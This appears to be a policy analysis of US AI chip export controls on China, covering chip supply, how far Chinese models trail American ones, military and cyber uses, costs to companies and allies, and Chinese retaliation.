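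Patents are also a poor guide to chip production. A company can patent a way of printing finer circuits long before it can make millions of working chips, and SMIC's yield problems are mostly in mass production. Patent counts can also miss important advances, such as the training methods that DeepSeek published.

More R&D can also mean that companies are paying to reproduce technology they could otherwise have bought. Huawei is developing CANN as an alternative to CUDA, which Chinese developers already had. CANN is so far worse than CUDA, but the US government cannot take it away. Liu, Liu and colleagues do not settle whether the extra research after 2007 made companies more productive.

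Leading-edge chips are probably harder for China to make itself than most of the goods in the 2007 study. The importers in that study increased their R&D within two years, and many of the products came from industries where China already had capable manufacturers. An advanced lithography machine requires a long chain of specialised suppliers. More research may help China make its own machines sooner, but these studies don't show how much sooner.

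Suppose, generously, that the controls raised Huawei's chip output by 41%, the same as the rise in patents after 2007. Without them, Huawei would have made about 624,000 H100e in 2026 instead of 880,000. The gain of 256,000 is less than a third of the 890,000 H200s that China could buy in a year under BIS's cap. On these assumptions, the controls would reduce China's computing power on balance for several years, and would increase it only if the extra research kept raising Huawei's output long afterwards.

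## What fewer chips mean for Chinese AI models and military use

The controls probably leave Chinese companies with fewer chips for several years, but their AI models will not necessarily get worse to the same degree. A laboratory short of chips can train for longer, borrow a rival's methods or turn customers away, and only some of these choices make its models worse.

### Training, experiments and serving

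AI companies use computing power in three main ways. First they run experiments, mostly small trial runs, to find out which ideas work. Then they train each model in a long run on a large cluster. Finally they run the finished model for users, which takes chips for as long as people use it.

A shortage is easiest to get around in the training run. Most of the work in a run follows a simple rule:

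operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, from November 2024, has 52 billion active parameters (the numbers in the model that it uses for each word). Tencent trained it on 7 trillion tokens (fragments of text), so the training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Tencent used H20 chips, each of which does about 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations in 90 days at 40% of its rated speed, so about 4,700 of them would have been enough to finish the training in that time. Chinese companies bought well over a million H20s before the ban of April 2025.

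Experiments take far more computing power than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training, and that final runs made up only a minority of that $5 billion. A laboratory with few chips can try fewer ideas and may never learn which of the untried ones would have worked. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to its next generation.

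Serving a model depends heavily on memory, so H20s and Huawei's chips do relatively well at it. But the newest models are very large. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). At one byte per parameter, one copy needs the memory of 18 H200s. One copy can serve many people at once, but a company with too few chips still has to raise its prices, slow its service or limit its customers.

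Training has also become more like serving a model to users, because more of it now involves generating text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success, so much of the work is generating the attempts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's newest model as its earlier Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". Post-training is the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Chips that are good only at generating text are therefore more useful to a laboratory than they were in 2022.

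### How many months behind

The usual way to measure the gap between Chinese and American models is to take a Chinese model's score and find when an American model first reached it. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Since January 2026, it has estimated that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, are an average of four months behind.

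Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (53). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another of that firm's indexes and found the model 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared in the meantime. The lag was only 52 days when customers first got access through Moonshot's own service, 12 days before the weights came out.

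Raschka's comparison leaves out Qwen4-Max because Alibaba did not release the weights. Alibaba said in November that the model outperformed both Claude Fable 5.1 and K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Fable 5.1 had come out about 11 weeks earlier. If Qwen4-Max is as good at other work, the best Chinese model was less than three months behind the best American one on public tests.

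Tests that laboratories cannot see in advance show a larger gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. DeepSeek's own results put the model about two months behind, but CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 96–97% on mathematics and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%, but on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's overall rating for V4 Pro was 460 points below GPT-5.5's. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

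CAISI works for a government with an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing the scores, and others have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 4–6 months behind on public ones and 8–10 months behind on private ones. If that difference of about four months applies to K3.1 Pro, the model is really six or seven months behind. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported near-parity based on Stanford's AI Index, with a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, but that percentage is hard to convert into months.

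| Measured by | Model | Date | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models (average) | 2023–2025 | 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models (average) | Since January 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 2 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 3 |

The GLM-5.2 figure comes from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), in which CAISI judged the model about equal to one OpenAI had released the previous December.

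A month of lag also means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. The open models that were four months behind in 2026 trailed by eight points on Epoch AI's index. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the best models after September 2024, gaining eight points would take about seven months. The gap in ability may therefore be holding steady or growing while the gap in months shrinks.

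### How much of a lag to expect

A rough calculation can turn a shortage of chips into months:

lag in years = ln(leader's computing power ÷ follower's) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective computing power)

Effective computing power grows with better methods as well as more chips. The computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year, and Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the amount needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together they multiply effective computing power by about 12.6 a year. A laboratory that knows the same methods but has a tenth of the leader's computing power would be about 11 months behind (ln(10) ÷ ln(12.6) = 0.91 years). Most of the measured lags are shorter, so Chinese laboratories are doing better than a tenfold shortage would predict.

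H200 sales at the American cap would increase the stock of chips inside China by about half. By the same formula, this would shorten the lag by ln(1.5) ÷ ln(12.6) years, or roughly two months, a substantial part of the gap of four to eight months. The difference matters most to people who, like Dwarkesh Patel, want the American lead to provide time to repair vulnerable software. The formula assumes that laboratories would divide the new chips among training, experiments and serving as they do now, and that nothing else limits their progress.

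### Signs that the shortage holds laboratories back

DeepSeek has described the problem in its research as well as in its founder's interviews. In its paper on V3.2, a model from December 2025, the company said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. DeepSeek also said V3.2 needed longer answers to match their quality. Kimi K3.1 Pro also tends to write at length. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* records that the model wrote 150 million tokens to complete the firm's tests, against a median of 87 million. Every token takes chip time, so a laboratory that makes up for weaker training with longer answers needs more chips to run its models.

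Moonshot wrote that each increase in computing power for reinforcement learning brought "stable, predictable returns". If so, more chips would have made K3.1 Pro better. But the company found enough computing power to greatly increase this training ten months after the H200 offer, when China had very few H200s.

Chinese AI companies earn so much less than their American rivals that they might buy fewer chips under any export rules, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of having less money. Some of these companies, however, could raise the money from investors. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its market value had reached $65 billion by July 2026, according to CAISI. Selling new shares worth 1% of that would raise $650 million, enough for about 24,000 H200s at $27,000 each. Z.ai's small revenue therefore does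 not explain why it has few chips, though its investors might reasonably ask when the chips would earn back their cost.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, thinks their future depends more on economics than on ability. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. If so, a company that turns customers away because it has too few chips to serve them would lose their feedback as well as their money.

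### Good models from small training runs

According to 4o4-ai's summary of his post, however, Lambert found it "surprising" that the best closed models had not increased their lead, given how much more computing power their makers had. Epoch AI estimates large differences in the computing power used for training. The last column converts its figures into the number of H100s needed to do the same work in 90 days at 40% of their rated speed.

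| Model | Released | Score on Epoch AI's index | Operations in training | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 139.3 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| Grok 3 (US) | February 2025 | 138.7 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 114,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b (US) | August 2025 | 139.6 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 1,600 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 21,000 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 145.3 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4,900 |
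| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 145.1 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 |

(Epoch AI calls the operations for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative.)

DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the training compute, and Kimi K2 Thinking came within five points of GPT-5 with a sixteenth of GPT-5's. These runs were small even by Chinese standards, since 1,400 H100s are less than 0.1% of the computing power that ChinaTalk counts inside China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger could in principle complete a training run as large as Grok 3's in about four months. China therefore had enough chips in total to train a much larger model in 2025, but they were divided among many companies, and most were being used to run experiments and serve customers.

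Huawei's chips have become more useful for training since DeepSeek gave up on training R2 with them. In January 2026 Z.ai announced an image generator trained entirely on Huawei hardware. Running models on Huawei's chips now looks routine, but training the largest models on Chinese chips is still new enough that companies such as Meituan advertise it.

### Whether scarcity made them efficient

Jensen Huang and others argue that the shortage taught Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024, on which R1 is based, is a good test of this claim because DeepSeek published its methods in detail. It trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which have slower links between chips than the H100. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage traffic between chips, and limited how many servers each token's data could travel to.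 They would have had much less reason to do this with H100s, so the controls very probably caused that work.

V3's other savings probably had less to do with the controls. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, an approach that Google researchers had demonstrated in 2017. It also compresses the data it keeps in memory while generating text. The controls had not reduced the memory on each chip, since the H800 had as much as the H100, but a laboratory with few chips has more reason to save memory.

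American companies with far more computing power also look for savings, because cheaper models leave them more profit and more chips for research. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as R1 after a similar amount of training, though it came out seven months later. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar overall ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This is a modest advantage for DeepSeek, which has supposedly had to specialize in efficiency, and prices also reflect how much profit each company wants. Alibaba, which has more chips than most Chinese companies, still advertises new savings. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the latest ones.

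The chip shortage seems to have determined which problems Chinese engineers worked on, and it may have made them work harder at saving computing power in general. It is much less likely to have made their models better than they would have been with ample chips. But having many chips does not guarantee a good model. Amazon is among the world's largest owners of AI chips, yet Raschka found its open-weight model, Ergo, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

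### Learning from American models

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, could make the chip shortage look less serious than it is. When a Chinese laboratory trains this way, its progress depends partly on American chips that the other model's developer used, not only on its own chips.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had used fake accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation. If accurate, the figures suggest that DeepSeek gained little from copying Anthropic's models. They do not cover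 other American models or answers already on the public internet.

The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's poor results in hacking tests fit the accusation that it learned from American models' answers. One possible reason is that American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on those answers would see few good examples. But Moonshot may have put fewer resources into training K3 for hacking. Moonshot also credits K3.1 Pro's improvement to reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, which doesn't require another model's answers.

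Distillation probably explains part of why Chinese models are closer to American ones than expected given their computing power, along with published research and the advantage of following someone else. If American companies became better at preventing distillation, the chip shortage would matter more. A laboratory that depends on copying would find it hard to take the lead, since it has to wait for a better model to copy.

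### What the Chinese military asks for

Much of the public evidence about military demand comes from tenders, in which units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) invite companies to supply equipment or software. Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In June 2025, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the official's covered more organisations and one purchase can produce several records.

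In February 2025, Norinco, a state arms maker, showed an autonomous support vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that a planning system built on DeepSeek could assess 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours.

Tenders show what a unit wants but seldom whether it received something that works. In 2025 Chinese local governments and companies were rushing to announce that they had adopted DeepSeek, so some military buyers may have named it in their tenders because it was fashionable. The most sensitive purchases are presumably secret, so the public records could also understate what the PLA is doing.

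### How many chips military uses need

DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes, so a headquarters could run R1 on one machine without an internet connection. Giving a thousand units one server each would take 8,000 H20s, or about 1,200 H100e, which is less than 0.1% of the computing power in China. A vehicle or drone would run a much smaller model on a much smaller chip.

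Intelligence work could need more chips. An agency might have a model like R1 read a trillion tokens of intercepted messages a day, about as much text as several million books. Reading each token takes roughly 2 × 37 billion operations, so the agency would need around 4,300 H100s running at a fifth of their rated speed. Smugglers could supply that many, and so could a Chinese cloud company if the state ordered it to help.

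Adapting a model takes little computing power too. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had built a tool called ChatBIT from an early version of Meta's Llama, an American model. The version they used had only 13 billion parameters, few enough to fit on a single data-centre chip. Llama was also free to download, so chip controls did not affect whether the Chinese military could get it.

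Cyberattacks are a better case for the controls because they depend on having the best model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 in July on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of them.

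These attacks cost little to run. The testers allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on the network, which would cost at most $1,000 at K3.1 Pro's price of $10 per million. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, so a military unit could keep trying until it succeeded, although defenders on a real network might notice. The PLA lacks a model that succeeds more often, and China would need chips for training and experiments to build one.

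Estimates of the lag in cyber ability are similar to those for general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

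Denying China another few hundred thousand chips would therefore not stop the uses that appear in the tenders. It could delay China by about two months in building a model that matches today's best American ones at hacking, if the earlier formula is roughly right. To cause even that delay, the United States would have to slow the civilian companies whose models the PLA can use.

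## What the controls cost companies in the United States and other countries

Export controls cost American companies sales in China, and critics fear that the lost revenue will leave those companies less money for research. The most thorough study found that 156 American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value after BIS restricted their Chinese customers. But nearly all its data come from before the AI boom, and Nvidia now makes almost $130 billion in profit in six months. The costs that still look serious fall mostly on other companies and other countries.

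### Suppliers that lost Chinese customers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. They estimated how each supplier's shares normally moved with the market, then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern around the day BIS restricted a customer. Over the following 20 days, the average supplier lost 2.5% of its value relative to the pattern, or $857 million. The total for 156 suppliers was about $130 billion.

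The average loss through two days after the announcement was 2.7%, with a 95% range of 1.5% to 3.8%, so the estimated dollar total could easily be 40% too high or too low. Investors were also guessing about future profits, and some probably feared further controls as well as the loss of one customer.

The $130 billion figure adds up the reactions to many announcements between 2010 and 2022, and a large share of the restricted customers were in telecoms or transport. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* also misreads the figure, attributing all of it to the chip rule of 7 October 2022. The main index of American chip shares fell by 8% after that rule but later recovered.

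Crosignani and colleagues also used difference-in-differences on company accounts from 2007 to 2022. They compared the affected suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no restricted customers. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%, their workforce by 6.6%, and their operating profit by a quarter of its average. Banks gave them fewer term loans and charged them more. The suppliers' capital investment did not clearly change.

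The fall in revenue is surprisingly large, since Chinese companies made up only 9.4% of the affected suppliers' customers and BIS had not restricted all of them. Restricted customers such as Huawei may have been unusually big buyers. The method may also exaggerate the loss a little. When BIS restricted the same customer several times, the main estimates include the supplier only if the first restriction hurt its shares most, which excludes 17 of the 156 cases. With those cases included, the results were similar but noisier.

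The suppliers also gave up business that was still legal. They ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted, and started 60–68% fewer new ones in China. They may have feared that those customers would resell the goods to a restricted company, or that BIS would restrict those customers next. This is good evidence that, at least in business, controls lead people to avoid more than the law prohibits, as critics claim.

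In the three years after a restriction, the American suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries. The restricted Chinese companies adapted better, keeping about the same number of suppliers by replacing American ones with Chinese ones. They also seem to have bought more from their existing suppliers in other countries. Revenue rose at non-American companies that supplied them, especially those in countries allied with the United States.

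### Whether the losses reduced research

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, measures research spending, which Crosignani and colleagues did not measure. It covers the 30 companies that were in the main index of chip shares in September 2024. Schumacher used what their managers had told investors to sort them into those affected by the 2019 listing of Huawei, those affected by the October 2022 rule, and the rest. The table compares the two years after each restriction with the two years before.

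| Restriction | R&D, affected companies | R&D, unaffected companies | Patents, affected companies | Patents, unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, 2019 | about +30% | about +30% | +21% | +12% |
| Chip rule, October 2022 | +68% | +27% | Not yet published | Not yet published |

The large increase in American companies' research in the second row is better explained by the growth of their market than by the October 2022 rule, as Schumacher also suggests. The rule restricted chips and machines for AI data centres, so the companies it affected were the ones selling to the fastest-growing part of the market. They might have increased their research even more without the rule.

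The first row is better evidence because it covers a period before the AI boom. It shows no sign of harm, but the groups are small, and an index chosen in 2024 excludes any company that had shrunk too much to qualify.

The two studies can both be right. A company that loses some revenue can cut staff and protect its research, which is consistent with the steady capital investment that Crosignani and colleagues found. The critics' worst case is what CSIS calls a "death spiral", in which lower sales lead to less research, worse products and still lower sales. Neither study found one, but they followed companies for only two or three years after each restriction, and such a decline could take longer.

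The controls have also left much of the Chinese market open. In 2022 China bought 31.4% of the world's chips, and American companies supplied 53.4% of those. American sales in China therefore made up about 17% of chip sales worldwide, and most were of ordinary chips that the AI rules do not restrict. Losing all of those sales would hurt American companies far more than losing only the restricted ones.

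### Nvidia after the AI boom

The suppliers in the New York Fed study suffered because they could not find other customers, but Nvidia has had no trouble finding them. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. Licensed H200 sales to China accounted for $2.4 billion of that, or 2%. For the next quarter, Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, and assumes no sales of data-centre computing hardware in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The forecast's margin of error, $3.9 billion, is larger than the $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China.

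A lack of money does not seem to limit Nvidia's research. The company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter, about three times its total operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include research. Additional revenue from China might have gone mostly to shareholders.

Jensen Huang estimates that the Chinese market is worth $50 billion a year, which would be about 11% of Nvidia's sales at their current rate. But because chips are in short supply, Nvidia can sell most of the chips it would have sold in China to customers elsewhere, so it loses much less than $50 billion a year.

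The scarcity may not last. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. If American cloud companies cut their spending, Nvidia would still owe much of this money and could not replace the lost sales by selling more in China. The controls could then suddenly become expensive for Nvidia, just when it had less money for research.

### Chipmaking equipment and the allies

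Makers of chipmaking equipment depend on a few large customers, so lost Chinese customers are harder for them to replace. American companies sold $5.9 billion worth of equipment to China in 2023, down 8% from $6.4 billion the year before, according to a Silverado Policy Accelerator report cited by CSIS. The drop may have been modest because Chinese factories bought more of the older machines that they could still get.

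*Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, from the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy (KIEP), reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell 32.5%, mainly in regions with advanced factories, including those where Samsung and SK hynix operate. Korea's exports to China dropped substantially, while the Netherlands' exports rose.

The difference between the Netherlands and Korea probably comes from what their companies sell. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that no other company can match, and for several years it could sell many of them to Chinese customers who had lost access to American tools. Korea's equipment makers have no comparable product. If they relied on orders from Korean-owned factories in China, they would have lost business when those factories bought fewer machines.

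KIEP's result seems to conflict with the European Commission study, which found a 66% rise in other countries' equipment exports to China. The two may measure different things, since KIEP's result covers imports from all countries, including the United States, while the Commission study covers how non-American suppliers responded. Chinese buying also varied widely from year to year, as factories stocked up before new rules. In both studies, some allies gained from controls that the United States imposed first.

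Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimated who would gain if the separation were complete. In this ITIF model, American companies stop selling any chips to China and lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Foreign competitors pick up nearly all of it:

| Companies based in | Extra sales in the first year |
|---|---|
| South Korea | $21 billion |
| European Union | $15 billion |
| Taiwan | $14 billion |
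| Japan | $12 billion |
| Mainland China | $9 billion |

Long concludes that the United States should keep its controls to a minimum. But the scenario goes far beyond any control now in force, and $77 billion is less than Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter. The split of the lost sales is more useful than the total. Four-fifths go to allies and partners of the United States and only 12% to Chinese companies, which suggests that Chinese chipmakers could not take over much of the market in the first year. The result also gives Washington a reason to persuade allies to adopt the same controls. Japan and the Netherlands both tightened their rules on equipment in 2023, the Netherlands after American pressure, and their companies then gave up some of the sales they had gained.

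### Data centres in South-East Asia and Brazil

Countries that make neither chips nor chipmaking machines have less influence over the rules. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's caps on how many chips a large middle group of countries could import, so the main harm to those countries was nearly two years of uncertainty.

The November 2026 rule that replaced them covers fewer countries but is already in force. According to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026), Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil face a licence requirement on advanced chips that also covers re-exports and transfers within each country. A Malaysian company therefore needs a US licence to resell these chips to another Malaysian company.

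American companies that run data centres in the five countries are exempt from this requirement. If Microsoft and a local company both plan to build in Johor, Microsoft can order its chips at once, while the local company must apply for a licence and explain the delay to its bank. Even if BIS approves every honest applicant, customers in a hurry will tend to choose Microsoft. The rule therefore shifts business towards American cloud companies, and some in Washington may see that as an advantage.

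Singapore's government has responded cautiously. It called Singapore a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said in an interview that officials were discussing the rule with American officials and that Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed was continuing (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*). Singapore has good reason to avoid a dispute with the United States because it needs the licences.

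Data-centre companies and their lenders reacted faster, putting off or cancelling billions of dollars of business within weeks. The rule was meant to stop some of these projects, which existed mainly to serve Chinese customers, but others were probably legitimate. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026), experts warned of damage to Southeast Asia's reputation and AI plans, though they also saw a chance to improve oversight.

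While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell elsewhere what it cannot ship to Johor, but the local company with a half-finished building there has no such alternative. Much of the cost of the November rule may therefore fall on countries that had no part in the dispute, and they could respond by looking for suppliers outside American control. Huawei is the obvious candidate, but it has too few chips for its customers in China.

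### Retaliation

China first responded to the chip controls by targeting American companies. In May 2023 it banned Micron's memory chips from some Chinese infrastructure after a security review that CSIS calls dubious. CSIS thinks the ban probably contributed to a 49% fall in Micron's revenue that financial year. The contribution must have been small, because the ban came in the last months of that year, after memory prices had already collapsed. China also blocked Intel's purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower by not ruling on it before the companies' deadline.

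China has more leverage through its control of minerals. It produces about 90% of the world's gallium and 60% of its germanium, which electronics makers need, and in July 2023 it announced restrictions on exporting them. In 2024 it banned most sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It has suspended that ban until 27 January 2027 but still forbids sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

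Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China introduced export controls on some of them in April 2025 and greatly expanded the controls that October. The October version also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. This copied the principle of the American foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims authority over chips made in Taiwan.

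After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the October controls for a year, and it has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027. The United States has suspended its rule on affiliates of Entity List companies until the same day. The matching dates suggest that each government is holding back its measure in exchange for the other's. If so, the threat of retaliation has already set back supporters of strict controls by keeping one of their rules out of force for over a year.

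Despite the truce, China still requires licences for seven rare earths that it restricted in April 2025, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the magnets of electric cars and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Chip controls are not the only cause. The two countries were also fighting over tariffs in 2025, and Beijing might have restricted the metals for that reason alone.

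*New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts China's share of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers at just over 5% by value. But China also holds about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, and running out of even a cheap material can stop a factory that has no other source. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* argues that the United States cannot make its chip industry self-sufficient but could greatly reduce China's leverage over it with mineral reserves and approved second suppliers. Arranging these would take time and money, adding to the cost of the dispute.

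### Which country has more to lose

If the United States and China cut economic ties more broadly, a chip shortage would probably hurt China more. Epoch AI estimated in October that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. Daniel Carey, a researcher at Epoch AI, used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to trace chips into the products that contain them. Carey modelled both a disruption in Taiwan and a decoupling of the US and Chinese economies.

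The estimate supports the view that chips are a good choice of weapon for Washington. But it covers only chips, so it is little help in predicting who would win if China retaliated by restricting rare earths. Greater exposure also does not mean that a government will give way sooner. Beijing seems willing to accept considerable economic harm, since it kept H200s out of the country when its own companies were asking for them.

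### When controls are worth their cost

Economists have begun to model when a country gains from restricting exports on its own. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, models trade in ideas. A company that licenses its technology to a foreign partner risks the partner breaking the agreement, and the risk rises when their governments are on bad terms. The company can charge higher royalties to compensate, but it will still license less technology. Worse relations therefore reduce the flow of technology even if no government restricts it. In the data, this flow is far more sensitive to political distance than trade in goods is, and it has become more sensitive still since 2017.

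In the model, the American government has no reason to add export controls if it cares only about how much its people can consume. Controls can be worthwhile if it also values being ahead of China in technology. If tighter controls make Chinese retaliation more likely, the best policy is somewhere between free trade and a complete ban.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a complete ban is worth 100 to American security and costs American companies 40, and half a ban has half the benefit and half the cost. Suppose also that retaliation would cost 50, and that its probability is the square of the ban's strictness, so it is unlikely under mild controls and certain under a complete ban.

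| Strictness | Security gain | Cost to companies | Expected cost of retaliation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 30 | 12 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 60% | 60 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 100% | 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

The best choice here is 60%. If the harm from retaliation were only 25, a complete ban would be best. If the security gain from a ban were 40 or less, the country should not restrict anything. The value of security and the harm from retaliation matter more in this example than the cost to companies, but economists have much better estimates of the cost to companies.

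Other models are more favorable to strict controls. Crosignani and colleagues cite one by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which comprehensive restrictions on chips could make the United States better off economically, and another in which a dominant country may be right to accept losses to its own companies. The models disagree partly because their assumptions about how technology spreads through trade differ. None of the three papers dates from after the boom in demand that let Nvidia double its revenue in a year, and a model based on today's shortage would probably show a lower cost to American chip designers. A model of American welfare would still leave out the cost to a data-centre company in Johor.

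## What happens to international research collaboration

Researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in the decade before 2025, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Critics of strict controls fear that this work will stop, and some of it probably has, but the decline began before the United States restricted any AI chips. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US–Chinese collaboration on AI peaked in 2019. BIS issued its first AI chip rule in 2022.

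### How chip rules can reach a laboratory

American export rules do not apply to most academic research, because they exclude published information and basic research whose results scientists are free to publish. An American and a Chinese professor therefore generally need no licence to write a paper together about a new way of training models, even if the Chinese professor works at a university on the Entity List, such as Beihang University or the Harbin Institute of Technology.

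An American professor needs a licence to send a colleague at Beihang University an AI chip or, in most cases, even an ordinary American instrument. The rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A Chinese doctoral student in California can normally run experiments on the university's H100s, because this rule concerns knowledge of how to make such chips. But a chip company would probably need a licence to let the same student work on its confidential designs. The law therefore restricts people who study how to make advanced chips much more than people who use them.

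A Chinese university that cannot buy H200 chips because of export controls runs fewer and smaller experiments, which makes it a less useful partner for some projects. However, its researchers have more reason to look for a partner with chips. The new licence requirement for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, in force since November 2026, could spread the shortage to universities outside the dispute, because it seems to cover universities as well as cloud companies.

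### The NeurIPS ban

Institutions also avoid things that the law allows. In March 2026, the AI conference NeurIPS announced in its new handbook that it would not accept papers from organisations under US sanctions, and linked to a government database of them. According to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, the database included organisations on the BIS Entity List, so the ban seemed to cover Huawei and many others. AcademicJobs' *CAST's Bold Move* puts the number of Chinese institutions covered at 873.

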